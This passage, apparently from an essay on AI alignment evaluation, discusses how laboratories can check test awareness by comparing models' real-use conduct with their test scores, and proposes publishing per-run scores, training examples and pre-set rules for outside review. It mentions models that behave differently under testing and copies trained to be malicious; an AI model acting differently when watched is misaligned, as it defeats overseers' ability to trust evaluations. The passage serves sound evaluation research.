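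Laboratories also have the best check on test awareness, because they can see how models behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests, and Hsu and Arnesen's comparison depended on such records. A laboratory could deploy the smaller aligned models internally on routine work and compare their conduct with their test scores, although it could hardly deploy copies it had trained to be malicious. It could let outsiders check its conclusions without releasing any of the models by publishing the scores for each run, the training examples and the rules it had fixed in advance.
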